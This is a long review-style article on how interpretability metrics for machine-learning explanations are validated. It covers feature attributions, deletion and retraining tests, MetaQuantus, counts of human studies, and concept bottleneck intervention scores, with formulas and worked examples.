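# Metrics for interpretability and whether they show that people understand

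## What the metrics try to measure

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a machine-learning model reaches its outputs. Engineers train such a model on many examples rather than writing its rules by hand. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the answers that people have supplied. Even if the finished model is very accurate, its makers may be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer.

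Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that people want explanations because some goals can't be fully specified. Engineers can't list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and a lender's idea of fairness may be too abstract to put into code. So people ask to see the model's reasoning and judge it for themselves. Since then, researchers have built dozens of metrics to score the quality of explanations. Many of these scores are computed without anyone trying to understand the explanation, which raises the question of what they measure.

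### A model that names birds

Much of the work on image models uses the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. A model trained on it takes a photograph and returns the name of a species. If it misidentifies a sparrow, nobody can simply read the reason from the model's computation, which *Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) describes as millions of parameters at work on thousands of pixels.

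An explanation is anything a method produces to show a person why the model gave its output. One common kind is a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input for its influence on the output. For photographs, researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap. If the model identifies bird species, red over a bird's wing means that the pixels there counted towards the species it named. Red over the branch behind the bird may mean that the model is wrongly relying on the background.

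A heatmap shows where the evidence was and leaves the viewer to work out what it was: a colour, a pattern, a shape. A concept bottleneck model supplies the words. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the job between two parts. One part, g, takes the photograph x and predicts a list of concepts ĉ that people have named in advance, such as wing colour or beak shape. The other part, f, predicts the species ŷ from that list and nothing else:

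ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

For the birds, Koh and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no attributes. The photograph affects the label only through this list, so a person can read the list, change an entry and have f recompute the label. Researchers call this an intervention. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that misses a sparrow's striped chest and predicts the wrong species. The user switches "striped chest" on, which corrects the label.

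Both kinds of explanation look easy to follow. Whether anybody does follow them is a separate matter, and inspecting the model cannot settle it.

### Why understanding needs a stand-in

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) treats interpretability as a latent property, one that nobody can set or observe directly. For example, an engineer could print out every parameter of the bird model without learning how well a birdwatcher understands it. Researchers therefore have to infer interpretability. They can vary things that influence it, such as the number of features in the model or the design of the screen, and measure things it influences, such as how well people predict the model's output or spot its mistakes.

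Interpretability also differs from one person to the next, so *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines it relative to a user. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of a clinician who thinks of autism and ADHD together, as developmental diseases, and so organises the same information differently from a layperson. Experts may prefer a larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one. A single interpretability score for a model is therefore incomplete unless the user is specified.

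In practice, understanding a model means being able to predict its outputs, state its rule or find its errors. Testing this requires experiments with people, which take time, money and often an ethics committee's approval. Researchers therefore use proxy metrics, which are measurable quantities that stand in for ones that are hard to measure. A familiar example is sparsity, which measures how few features a model or an explanation uses, on the theory that a short explanation is easier to take in.

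In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) propose a proxy that replaces the person with a fixed formula. They acknowledge that this removes the cost and variance of user studies but measures only what the formula can extract from an explanation. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) reports that there is no agreed list of such proxies, even for image models alone.

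### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by who takes part and what they do, and later researchers have largely kept their scheme.

In an application-grounded evaluation, experts do their real job. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which three professional fraud analysts reviewed online purchases that a shop's working model had flagged as doubtful. The analysts saw the transaction data alone, the data with the model's risk score, or the data with the score and a feature attribution listing the six most influential features. They reviewed 500 transactions in each condition. With the score and no explanation, they took 51 seconds per decision on average. With explanations from three popular methods, they took 58 to 67 seconds,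 and their decisions were no better on the measure that matters to the merchant, the share of possible revenue lost to mistakes. Explanations made of randomly chosen features did about as well as the real ones.

Three analysts is a very small sample. They also went through the conditions in sequence, so practice may have obscured some of the differences. Still, few experiments come closer to the setting where a company would use such explanations.

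A human-grounded evaluation tests people on a simplified task. Bogani and colleagues simplified the bird task for 342 paid online participants, who sorted photographs into two sparrow species instead of 200 bird species. The model offered six concepts instead of 112, to demand less of the participants' attention. Participants without help got 73% right, those shown the model's label got 79%, those shown the label and its concepts got 82%, and those who could also edit the concepts got 83%. Both groups that saw concepts did reliably better than the unaided group, but neither did reliably better than the group that saw only the label, so it remains unclear how much the concepts helped participants as a whole. Doshi-Velez and Kim also classify forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output on new inputs, as human-grounded evaluation.

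A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Koh and colleagues' test of interventions is an example. They introduce the idea with a radiologist who corrects a model's reading of a knee x-ray, but in their experiments they "simulate this injection of human knowledge" with a program that copies the true concept values from the dataset's labels. They then record how much the model's accuracy improves.

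Cheaper evaluations tend to be further from anything a user does. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most suitable for types of model that somebody has already tested on people, and also allow them for methods at an early stage or where an experiment on people would be unethical. On this account, a researcher who reports that a new method gives sparser explanations is relying on an earlier experiment that showed sparser explanations help. Without that experiment, a better sparsity score doesn't show that the new explanations are more helpful. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed the choice of proxies for real applications among the field's open problems.

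### What it takes to validate a metric

Validity is the degree to which a metric reflects what it is said to measure. Many American school districts rate teachers by the change in their pupils' test scores, which stands in for teacher effectiveness because nobody can observe effectiveness directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses these ratings to show how a measure can go wrong. Understanding cannot be observed directly either, so metrics for explanations raise the same questions about validity.

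| Kind of validity | Asked of a teacher rating | Asked of an interpretability metric |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the ratings look plausible? | Does the metric seem a sensible thing to compute? |
| Convergent | Do they agree with other measures, such as a principal's reviews? | Does it agree with other metrics? |
| Known-groups | Do they separate teachers already known to be strong from those known to be weak? | Does it put an intact explanation above one that researchers have damaged? |
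| Predictive | Do they forecast how pupils fare later? | Does it forecast how well people predict the model or find its errors? |

Jacobs and Wallach set out several kinds of validity, including face, convergent and predictive validity. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), a paper on measures for social science, describes the known-groups test. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's list to language models that judge texts in place of people.

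The teacher ratings have face validity, since pupils of a good teacher ought to improve, but they do poorly on closer inspection. Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Sarah Wysocki, another teacher, got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents. Disagreements like these are a warning that a measure may be flawed. Two measures can also share a flaw, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Scores that treat arrests as a record of crimes will probably agree with each other, but all of them will miss crimes that led to no arrest.

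A researcher can gather face, convergent and known-groups evidence for an interpretability metric without asking anyone to understand a model. Only a predictive test with a human outcome checks the link to people. (Agreement with a measure that itself comes from people, such as their success at predicting the model, amounts to the same check under another name.)

Selbæk and Hammer evaluated their metric without that check. It rebuilds the model's predictions from the explanation alone and scores how closely they match the real ones. They used this metric and five established ones to rank four explanation methods on the same data and model. Their metric agreed moderately with two of the five, with average rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.43, and hardly at all with the other three. They then damaged explanations by adding noise or shuffling the values, and counted how often each metric scored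 the intact version higher. Theirs did so 97% of the time, while two of the established metrics, complexity and sparseness, did so only about a third of the time, which is worse than chance.

Complexity and sparseness both give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features, which seems desirable when the readers are human. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that face validity is no evidence that a metric ranks explanations properly. Neither metric is meant to detect errors, and both may track how easy an explanation is to read, but the experiment didn't test this because nobody in it read an explanation. The same limit applies to the metric that did well. Selbæk and Hammer point out that it would give a high score to an explanation scattered over forty features, which would be useless to a practitioner. Their test with damaged explanations is good evidence that the metric tracks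 how well an explanation matches the model, but it doesn't show whether people understand the explanation.

### How often researchers test on people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to count the explainable AI papers that test their claims of explainability with people. With a professional librarian, they searched Scopus, a large index of scholarly literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. A narrower search for terms suggesting human involvement left 253. The team read those and set aside 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 reported some form of human study, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254. In an article by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, Suh recalls that they had expected 40%, or 30% if they were being pessimistic.

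The figure is almost certainly too low. The team read only the 253 papers and in effect counted all others as untested. A paper was among the 253 only if its title or abstract had a word such as "human" or "user" shortly before a word such as "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The search terms included neither "study" nor "participant", so an abstract that announced "a user study with 60 participants" would not have matched on those words. The abstract of Amarasinghe and colleagues' paper doesn't contain a matching pair either, even though their study involved professional fraud analysts.

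Another problem is that the total of 18,254 includes papers that didn't need a user study. Suh and colleagues mention scientists who use explanations to make discoveries that experts can check directly, though they believe such cases are a small minority. The search also left out review articles, workshop papers and work in languages other than English, and it is hard to guess how this affected the percentage. On the other hand, the team was generous about what counted as a human study. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts.

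Suh and colleagues answer that even a tenfold error would bring the share only to 7%. An earlier review suggests that the error may be larger than that, at least for prominent work. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), by Meike Nauta and colleagues, covered some 300 papers from leading conferences and found that 58% applied a quantitative evaluation and 33% offered only anecdotal evidence. Suh and colleagues cite its finding that one paper in five involved actual users. One in five is probably the better estimate for papers that propose an explanation method at a major conference.

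Both counts concern tests of explanation methods. To test a metric, researchers must also score a set of explanations with it, measure how well people understand the model with those same explanations, and check whether the two results correlate. A paper can include a good user study without making this comparison.

Researchers hold four views on what to measure. Some would measure correctness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects what drives the model, because they say an explanation that misdescribes the model cannot help anyone understand it. Many builders of concept bottleneck models measure how fast accuracy rises as a program corrects the concepts, since a model that responds well to corrections seems to use the concepts as people mean them. Others hold that people show understanding by what they can do, so the only way to measure it is to test them, for instance by having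 them predict the model's outputs. The newest proposal is to give the explanation to a language model and use its answers or ratings in place of a person's.

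## The case for checking explanations against the model

An explanation can satisfy everyone who reads it and still misdescribe the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with its supposed reasons. If the reasons sound sensible but played no part in the prediction, the judge may still rely on them in deciding about the defendant's liberty. Jacovi and Goldberg think a convincing but false explanation may be the worst case. They want researchers to check explanations against the model without relying on people's opinions.

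### Why people make poor judges of correctness

Researchers often confuse an explanation's correctness, which Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness, with its plausibility, or how convincing people find it. An explanation can have one without the other. For example, a company could explain one program's decisions by training a second program to imitate reasons that people have written. These explanations would probably sound convincing, but nothing would ensure that they matched the first program's computation.

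Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people shouldn't judge whether explanations are correct. Anyone who could tell would already know how the model works and wouldn't need the explanation. Everyone else can only compare it with their own idea of a good reason, so their ratings measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg reject answer keys written by people for a similar reason. If annotators mark the words that a model ought to rely on, a heatmap that matches their marks shows only agreement with the annotators. The model may have used other words, especially when its output was wrong, and people want explanations of wrong outputs too.

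In an extreme case from *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) used an image network with random, untrained parameters. They altered photographs, too slightly for anyone to notice, until the network labelled 99.96% of them correctly. The network had learned nothing about the objects in the photographs, so a correct heatmap of its evidence should look senseless, and a viewer would probably conclude that the heatmap was wrong.

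Jacovi and Goldberg also distrust users' improved performance on a task as evidence for an explanation. They imagine a system whose heatmaps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though every heatmap was false. They could find the model's errors, which is one of the usual signs of understanding, without knowing anything about how the model works.

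*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls pursuing plausibility an ethical issue, because a persuasive explanation benefits whoever gives it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses the distinction, along with Jacovi and Goldberg's view that correctness comes in degrees.

### Deletion and insertion curves

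The most common way to test an explanation without human judges is to remove the parts of the input that it ranks highest and see whether the model's output changes. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two such tests for images, along with a new heatmap method. It gives the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the model recognised the car partly from the road, a correct heatmap should highlight the road, but this would lower a score based on how well the heatmap covers the car.

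Their deletion test removes the parts of an input one after another, starting with the most important according to the explanation. Suppose the input has n parts, and let p(k) be the probability that the model gives to its original label once the top k parts are gone. The score is the area under the curve of p:

deletion = (1/n) × Σ ½[p(k − 1) + p(k)], summed over k = 1 to n

A low score is good because it means the probability fell early. For example, a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative might receive the four-word review "a truly dreadful film". The probabilities in this example are invented. One explanation ranks the words in the order "dreadful", "truly", "film", "a". Another ranks them in the opposite order.

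| Words removed | First explanation: text left | Probability of "negative" | Second explanation: text left | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a truly dreadful film | 0.96 | a truly dreadful film | 0.96 |
| 1 | a truly … film | 0.56 | … truly dreadful film | 0.96 |
| 2 | a … … film | 0.52 | … truly dreadful … | 0.94 |
| 3 | a … … … | 0.50 | … … dreadful … | 0.90 |
| 4 | … … … … | 0.50 | … … … … | 0.50 |

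For the first explanation, the averages of neighbouring probabilities are 0.76, 0.54, 0.51 and 0.50, so its deletion score is 2.31 / 4, or about 0.58. The second explanation's score is 3.53 / 4, or about 0.88. The explanation that put "dreadful" first therefore does better on this test.

Insertion instead starts from a blank input and restores the parts in order of importance. A good explanation makes the probability rise early, so a higher score is better. With the same invented numbers, the first explanation scores 0.88 and the second 0.58. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) cites an example from Petsiuk and colleagues in which hiding about 4% of a photograph's pixels, in the order their method gave, changed the label.

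### Removal followed by retraining

A photograph with grey holes in it is unlike anything the model saw in training. If the model then fails, the cause may be the missing evidence or the holes themselves. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to separate these causes with a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which trains a new model on photographs with the same kind of holes.

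The procedure starts with a heatmap for every image in the training set and the test set. In each image x, a mask m marks the top fraction t of pixels with 1 and the rest with 0. The researcher replaces the marked pixels with the average colour c:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · c

A new model then learns from the altered training images, and its accuracy on the altered test images is the score. Lower accuracy means the heatmap identified more of the useful information. Hooker and colleagues repeated this for several values of t, training five models for each because results vary between training runs.

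Retraining made a large difference in their results. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their model reached 76.68% accuracy with intact images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining but only to 63.53% with it. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the altered images being unlike those the model was trained on. Three popular heatmap methods had seemed to work in the test without retraining, but with retraining they did no better than a random choice of pixels. Two methods that combine many noisy heatmaps did much better. This ranking applies to the image models and heatmap methods of 2018, but any test that removes parts of the input still has to account for how the gaps themselves affect the model.

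### Overlap with a known region

Other metrics compare the heatmap with a region that somebody has marked as relevant. In the pointing game, an explanation scores a hit if its single most important pixel falls within the region:

pointing game = hits / (hits + misses)

A finer version, relevance mass accuracy, uses the whole heatmap and divides the importance inside the region by the total importance.

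Both take little effort to run and are easy to follow, but they usually rely on a region that people drew around the object, and Jacovi and Goldberg reject that sort of answer key. Wang and Wang used a model simple enough to read directly to show what can go wrong. It recognised handwritten digits by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the products, so the products served as a correct explanation. They then gave the top left pixel a large weight for all ten digits. Every digit's total rose by the same amount, so accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the pointing-game score fell from 100% to 0%.

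This example is a slightly unfair test of the metric, because a pixel that helps all ten digits equally can't explain why the model chose a 7 over a 1, and a reader might well want an explanation to leave it out. Still, overlap is evidence of correctness only if the researcher has good reason to think that the model uses the marked region.

### Over 400 metrics

Each of these tests has many variants. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) set out to collect every metric that scores explanations automatically. They reviewed 1,459 papers, read 866 in full and kept the 362 that introduced a metric or a new variant of one. They found more than 400 metrics in these papers and sorted them into 41 groups by what each metric computes.

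Correctness was the most common aim, with 18 groups of metrics that address it and three more that partly do. The group that includes deletion tests, which use the explanation to choose what to alter in the input, covers 75 papers. The group for comparison with a dataset whose relevant parts are known or marked covers 119, and the one for retraining covers 10. These figures count papers that proposed a version of the metric, so they don't show how often researchers use it.

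Dembinsky and colleagues found that few metrics come with a threshold for a good score. A deletion score of 0.2 means little by itself, and researchers can use it only to compare explanations of the same model on the same data. Even then, the result depends on which variant of the metric they use.

### How researchers validate these metrics without people

Nobody has a list of correct explanations for a large network, so researchers look for cases where they know at least part of the answer.

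One way to check a heatmap against the model is to replace the model's trained parameters with random numbers. If the heatmap stays the same, it can't depend on anything the model learned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* credits this test to Adebayo and colleagues in 2018. The test was designed for explanation methods, but it can also be used on metrics, since a sound metric should give worse scores to explanations taken from a randomized model. Several groups have found confounding factors that affect the test's results.

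Researchers can also build the data so that the answer is known. Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which depended on the quantity that decided the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the four informative ones last, and removed them in that order. Without retraining, the model's accuracy fell early, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until the first 12 features were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

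Hooker and colleagues read this as a success for retraining, but the early fall may have been partly real. All 16 features shared a large random disturbance, so the original model could use the 12 uninformative features to estimate the disturbance and subtract it. If it did, removing those features took away something it relied on, whereas a retrained model can learn to manage without them. Retraining may therefore measure which features hold information about the label, which isn't quite the same as which features the original model used. With all artificial data, the researcher knows which features decide the label, but the model may have found another way to predict it.

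MetaQuantus, which Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, tests the metrics themselves. It first disturbs the input or the model's parameters so slightly that the label stays the same. A good metric should then give similar scores and keep the competing explanation methods in the same order. It next disturbs them enough to change the label, and now the scores should change and get worse. This yields four numbers between 0 and 1:

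MetaQuantus score = ¼ × (stable scores + stable ranking + changed scores + worse scores)

On ImageNet, pixel-flipping, a form of deletion test, scored 0.70, and the pointing game scored 0.54. Faithfulness correlation, which removes random groups of pixels and checks whether the drop in output matches their importance, scored 0.48. None of the ten metrics came close to 1. However, one of the four numbers behind each score is an average p-value, which tends to be near 0.5 when noise only shifts the scores slightly up or down, so even an excellent metric would usually fall short of 1. The pointing game scored low because it hardly reacted to strong disturbances. In one of the two tests, it gave the disrupted explanation a worse score only 2.6% of the time. Hedström and colleagues suggest that when the object fills much of the photograph, almost any heatmap will count as a hit.

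These results are from 2023 and concern image classifiers. Hedström and colleagues claim only that MetaQuantus shows whether a metric is reliable, meaning that it behaves consistently. It can't show whether the metric is valid, because that would require knowing the correct explanation. A metric could therefore pass every test while measuring something other than correctness.

### Objections and replies

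Critics say that deletion tests measure the model's reaction to damaged inputs. Deleting a word from a review can leave a phrase like "a truly film", and the model's answer may owe as much to the broken grammar as to the missing word. Wang and Wang found clear signs of this problem in images. When they removed pixels from ImageNet photographs without retraining the model, removing random pixels lowered its score faster at first than removing those chosen by Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method. Grad-CAM picks out solid patches, while random removal leaves isolated specks all over the image. They then removed random pixels from within the area that Grad-CAM had ranked highest. This lowered the score more than either method alone, so both the location of the pixels and the speckled pattern mattered.

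Retraining the model deals with much of the strangeness, but it seems to introduce the opposite bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each photograph in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset without using any explanation or knowledge of the model. A retrained model still got 71% right when they removed scattered pixels, but only 28% when they removed a single random rectangle. Because the test counts a larger drop in accuracy as a sign of a better explanation, it would rate the rectangle far above the scattered pixels.

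Song and colleagues then blurred the heatmaps of several methods. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it can't add information about the model and may destroy some. It still improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score on ROAD, a variant designed to remove some of ROAR's biases, in 78 of 81, though some of the differences were small. Song and colleagues don't want researchers to abandon the tests. They recommend that papers report how smooth each heatmap is beside its score, which seems a reasonable minimum, so that readers can see whether smoothness might explain a better score.

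Neither version of the test works well when the input repeats information. If a review calls a film "dreadful and awful", removing one word may leave the output unchanged even though the model used both. Hooker and colleagues therefore remove more and more of the input and look for a sudden fall in the output once none of the repeated information is left.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, avoid damaged inputs altogether by comparing real ones. Suppose a model labels a landscape as savannah and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Their first measure, consistency, is the probability that another image with the same explanation gets the same label. Their second, sufficiency, is the probability that another image with a zebra in it gets that label, whatever explanation the system attached to it. For a model f and an explanation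 e(x):

consistency = P[f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x)]

sufficiency = P[f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) is also true of x′]

Checking for consistency suits explanations that are rules, which apply to many inputs. It is much harder to do with heatmaps, because two photographs almost never produce the same one. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that nobody can verify an explanation system from examples unless its explanations repeat to some extent. Consistency alone is also easy to achieve, since an "explanation" that only repeated the label would be perfectly consistent.

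Another problem is choosing the filling that replaces the removed parts. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that a classifier may classify an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon. They therefore used a blurred copy of the photograph as the starting point for insertion. For deletion they used a plain colour, because a good classifier can often recover a small blurred patch from its surroundings. These choices are sensible, but Wang and Wang point out that no filling has been shown to carry no information. Hedström and colleagues cite earlier studies in which changing the filling, for instance from random values to black, altered the ranking of explanation methods. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, warn that researchers can adjust such settings until their own method ranks first. A researcher can guard against this by fixing the filling in advance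 and repeating the test with others. A ranking that holds under several fillings deserves more confidence, but if the ranking changes, there is no obvious way to choose among the results.

Metrics with the same stated aim can also disagree. In one of Hedström and colleagues' examples, the same heatmap method ranked first of three on one measure of correctness and last on another. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports results from Petsiuk and colleagues' insertion and deletion tests on 100 ImageNet photographs. Petsiuk and colleagues' own method, RISE, scored best on insertion, with 0.50 compared with 0.28 for a method called LRP. On deletion, where lower is better, LRP scored best with 0.014, and RISE scored 0.044.

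*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains some of this disagreement. It argues that deletion favours sharp heatmaps, because removing a few well-chosen patches makes the probability drop quickly. Insertion starts from an empty image, so a more spread-out heatmap does better by restoring more of the useful surroundings. The paper prefers deletion because its early steps stay close to the original photograph. Hedström and colleagues prefer to use several kinds of metric together, as do Dembinsky and colleagues. That is reasonable if the metrics mostly agree, but if they don't, the researcher needs grounds other than the scores for deciding which metric matters.

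Jacovi and Goldberg expected such problems because an explanation is simpler than the model it describes. It must leave something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They therefore asked for measures of how correct an explanation is for a particular model, task or type of input. Such measures are a fair answer to anyone who demands perfection, but the biases found by Wang and Wang and by Song and colleagues affect them too.

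### What the view claims about people

Supporters of this view do not claim that checking an explanation against the model shows whether it helps people. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that researchers should study whether explanations help users, and say that for systems meant to assist a decision, the final measure is how well the user decides. They object only to treating good decisions as evidence that the explanation is correct. Dasgupta and colleagues say an explanation must make sense to its user and reflect the model accurately. They work on the second requirement and leave the first to further research because it depends on how people think. Dembinsky and colleagues catalogue more than 400 automatic metrics but still call evaluation with people the gold standard for judging whether an explanation helps anyone.

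To understand how a model works, people therefore need a correct explanation, but nobody in this group argues that correctness is enough. Hedström and colleagues note that a correct explanation may be too complex for its user to follow. The view also doesn't imply that a small gain in correctness improves understanding. A better deletion score is evidence only that a heatmap matches the model more closely, and biases in the test can weaken that evidence.

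## The case for measuring recovery after corrections

Researchers have to test whether a heatmap matches the model it describes, because the two are separate. A concept bottleneck model, by contrast, uses its list of concepts to compute the label, so researchers can correct an entry and see whether the label improves. Many builders of these models treat quick recovery after corrections as a sign of interpretability.

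Koh and colleagues argue for this by comparing bottleneck models with ordinary networks. Researchers can look for concepts in an ordinary network by training a small extra model, called a probe, to read them from the network's internal values. A probe might detect a narrow joint space in a knee x-ray, but the network may not use that fact when it grades the arthritis. Koh and colleagues call such interpretations "suggestive but fraught" because it is unclear how to change one concept in an ordinary network without changing the others. A bottleneck makes this easy, so people can check whether the model would still have predicted severe arthritis if it had not found the joint space too narrow.

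### How a program makes the corrections

The test needs a trained model and a dataset that lists the true value of each concept. For every test image, a program replaces some of the predicted concepts with those true values, and the model recomputes the label. If S is the set of corrected concepts, the new label is

ŷ = f(c̃), where c̃ⱼ = cⱼ for each concept j in S, and c̃ⱼ = ĉⱼ for the rest

The program repeats this with one correction, two corrections and so on. Plotting accuracy against the number of corrections gives an intervention curve.

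Koh and colleagues call the program an oracle because it always supplies the true value. No person takes part, though later papers sometimes obscure this. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) calls its test "human intervention", although the correction adds the top-ranked concept for the image's true class to a caption. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use the same heading for a test in which an object-detection program supplied the concept labels, so people supplied neither the corrections nor the labels they were based on.

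Koh and colleagues used ten concepts, such as bone spurs and joint-space narrowing, to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3 for knee x-rays. Correcting two of the concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

Correcting concepts for the bird photographs required more decisions. Koh and colleagues corrected related concepts together, so one correction set the wing's colour, not just whether it was red. They also left a concept uncorrected if the photograph didn't show that part of the bird. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the common alternative of setting such concepts to zero. They used only photographs for which the model already had every concept right, so the corrections should have changed nothing, but the error rate rose to more than seven times its starting level. A zero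 counts as evidence that the bird lacks the feature, but a black tern still has black wings when they are out of view.

The "true" values for the birds also describe the species, not the photograph. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings. This removes a lot of noise, but a fully corrected list then comes close to naming the species. Shin and colleagues found that correcting every concept reduced the error to 0% on birds but left it at about 29% on SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images. They also describe black terns with white underparts. The dataset lists the underparts as black, so the program gets the right species by entering something false about the bird in the picture. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their bird results are optimistic because they assume that experts never make mistakes and that all birds of a species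 look alike.

### Independent, sequential and joint training

How well a model recovers depends heavily on how its two parts were trained. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training g, which predicts the concepts, and f, which predicts the label from those concepts.

In independent training, g learns to predict concepts from images, while f learns to predict labels from the true concepts. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included. In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising a combined loss, where a loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse:

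total loss = label loss + λ × concept loss

A large λ puts more weight on getting the concepts right, and a small one puts more weight on the label.

Before corrections, f receives predicted concepts, and afterwards it receives true ones. An independent model's f learned from true concepts, so the model should do poorly before corrections and well after them. Koh and colleagues found this pattern on the x-rays. On the birds, the independent model had a higher error rate before corrections (24.0%) than the joint model (19.9%), but corrections helped it more. An ordinary network's error rate was 17.5%.

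Part of this difference may come from how the program enters a correction. In the sequential and joint bird models, f takes unbounded scores rather than yes-or-no values, so no number obviously means "yes". Koh and colleagues used the 5th or 95th percentile of the scores in the training data. When they trained a joint model whose f takes probabilities, it responded better to corrections, but its error before any correction rose to 22.4%. Tests that delete pixels have a similar problem, because they also give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on.

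Koh and colleagues also trained a joint x-ray model with a very small λ, so training put little weight on learning the concepts correctly. Replacing the model's concepts with the true ones made its predictions slightly worse. This is good evidence for the test, because it identified a model that the researchers had set up to learn concepts poorly.

Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the idea that recovery measures interpretability. They replaced the small network they had used for f on the x-rays with a linear formula, which multiplies each concept by a weight and adds up the results. Such a formula is far easier to read than a network. The models were about as accurate as before, yet corrections helped them less, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

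### Scores drawn from the curve

Researchers usually reduce the curve to one number. The invented figures below show the accuracy of two models, in per cent, after a program corrects up to four concepts.

| Concepts corrected | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 80 |
| 1 | 80 | 82 |
| 2 | 85 | 84 |
| 3 | 88 | 86 |
| 4 | 90 | 95 |

Write Acc(k) for the accuracy after k corrections and n for the largest number of corrections. Four common scores then come out as follows.

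| Score | Definition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain within a budget of two | Acc(2) − Acc(0) | 15 points | 4 points |
| Corrections needed to halve the error | smallest k at which the error is at most half of its starting value | 2 | 4 |
| Average accuracy | mean of Acc(0) to Acc(n) | 82.6% | 85.4% |
| Endpoint accuracy | Acc(n) | 90% | 95% |

Model A gains more from its first corrections and halves its error sooner, but Model B has the higher average and endpoint. A doctor with time for one correction per patient would do better with B, which reaches 82%, while one with time for two or three would do better with A. None of the four scores shows that the better model depends on the number of corrections, and if a paper reports only one score, that choice determines which model looks better.

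Small changes in a definition matter too. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, leave the uncorrected accuracy out of their average, which would narrow B's lead from 2.8 points to 1. They also report the average gain per correction:

average gain = (1/n) × Σ [Acc(k) − Acc(k − 1)], summed over k = 1 to n

The middle terms of this sum cancel, leaving (Acc(n) − Acc(0)) / n. This is 5 points for A and 3.75 for B, so the paper's two scores would rank these models in opposite orders.

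*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) instead counts, for each image the model got wrong, how many concepts the program must correct before the label is right.

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, replace accuracy with loss. Their measure, which they call intervenability, is the average drop in loss:

intervenability = E[L(ŷ, y) − L(ŷ′, y)]

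Here y is the true label, ŷ the prediction before the corrections, ŷ′ the prediction after them and L the loss. The average is over the test data and over corrections drawn from a distribution π, which specifies which concepts the program changes and to what. This measure can detect improvements too small to change the predicted label. If a correction raises the probability of the right species from 0.5 to 0.8, the usual loss (the negative natural logarithm of that probability) falls from 0.69 to 0.22, a gap of 0.47, even if the model already named the right species.

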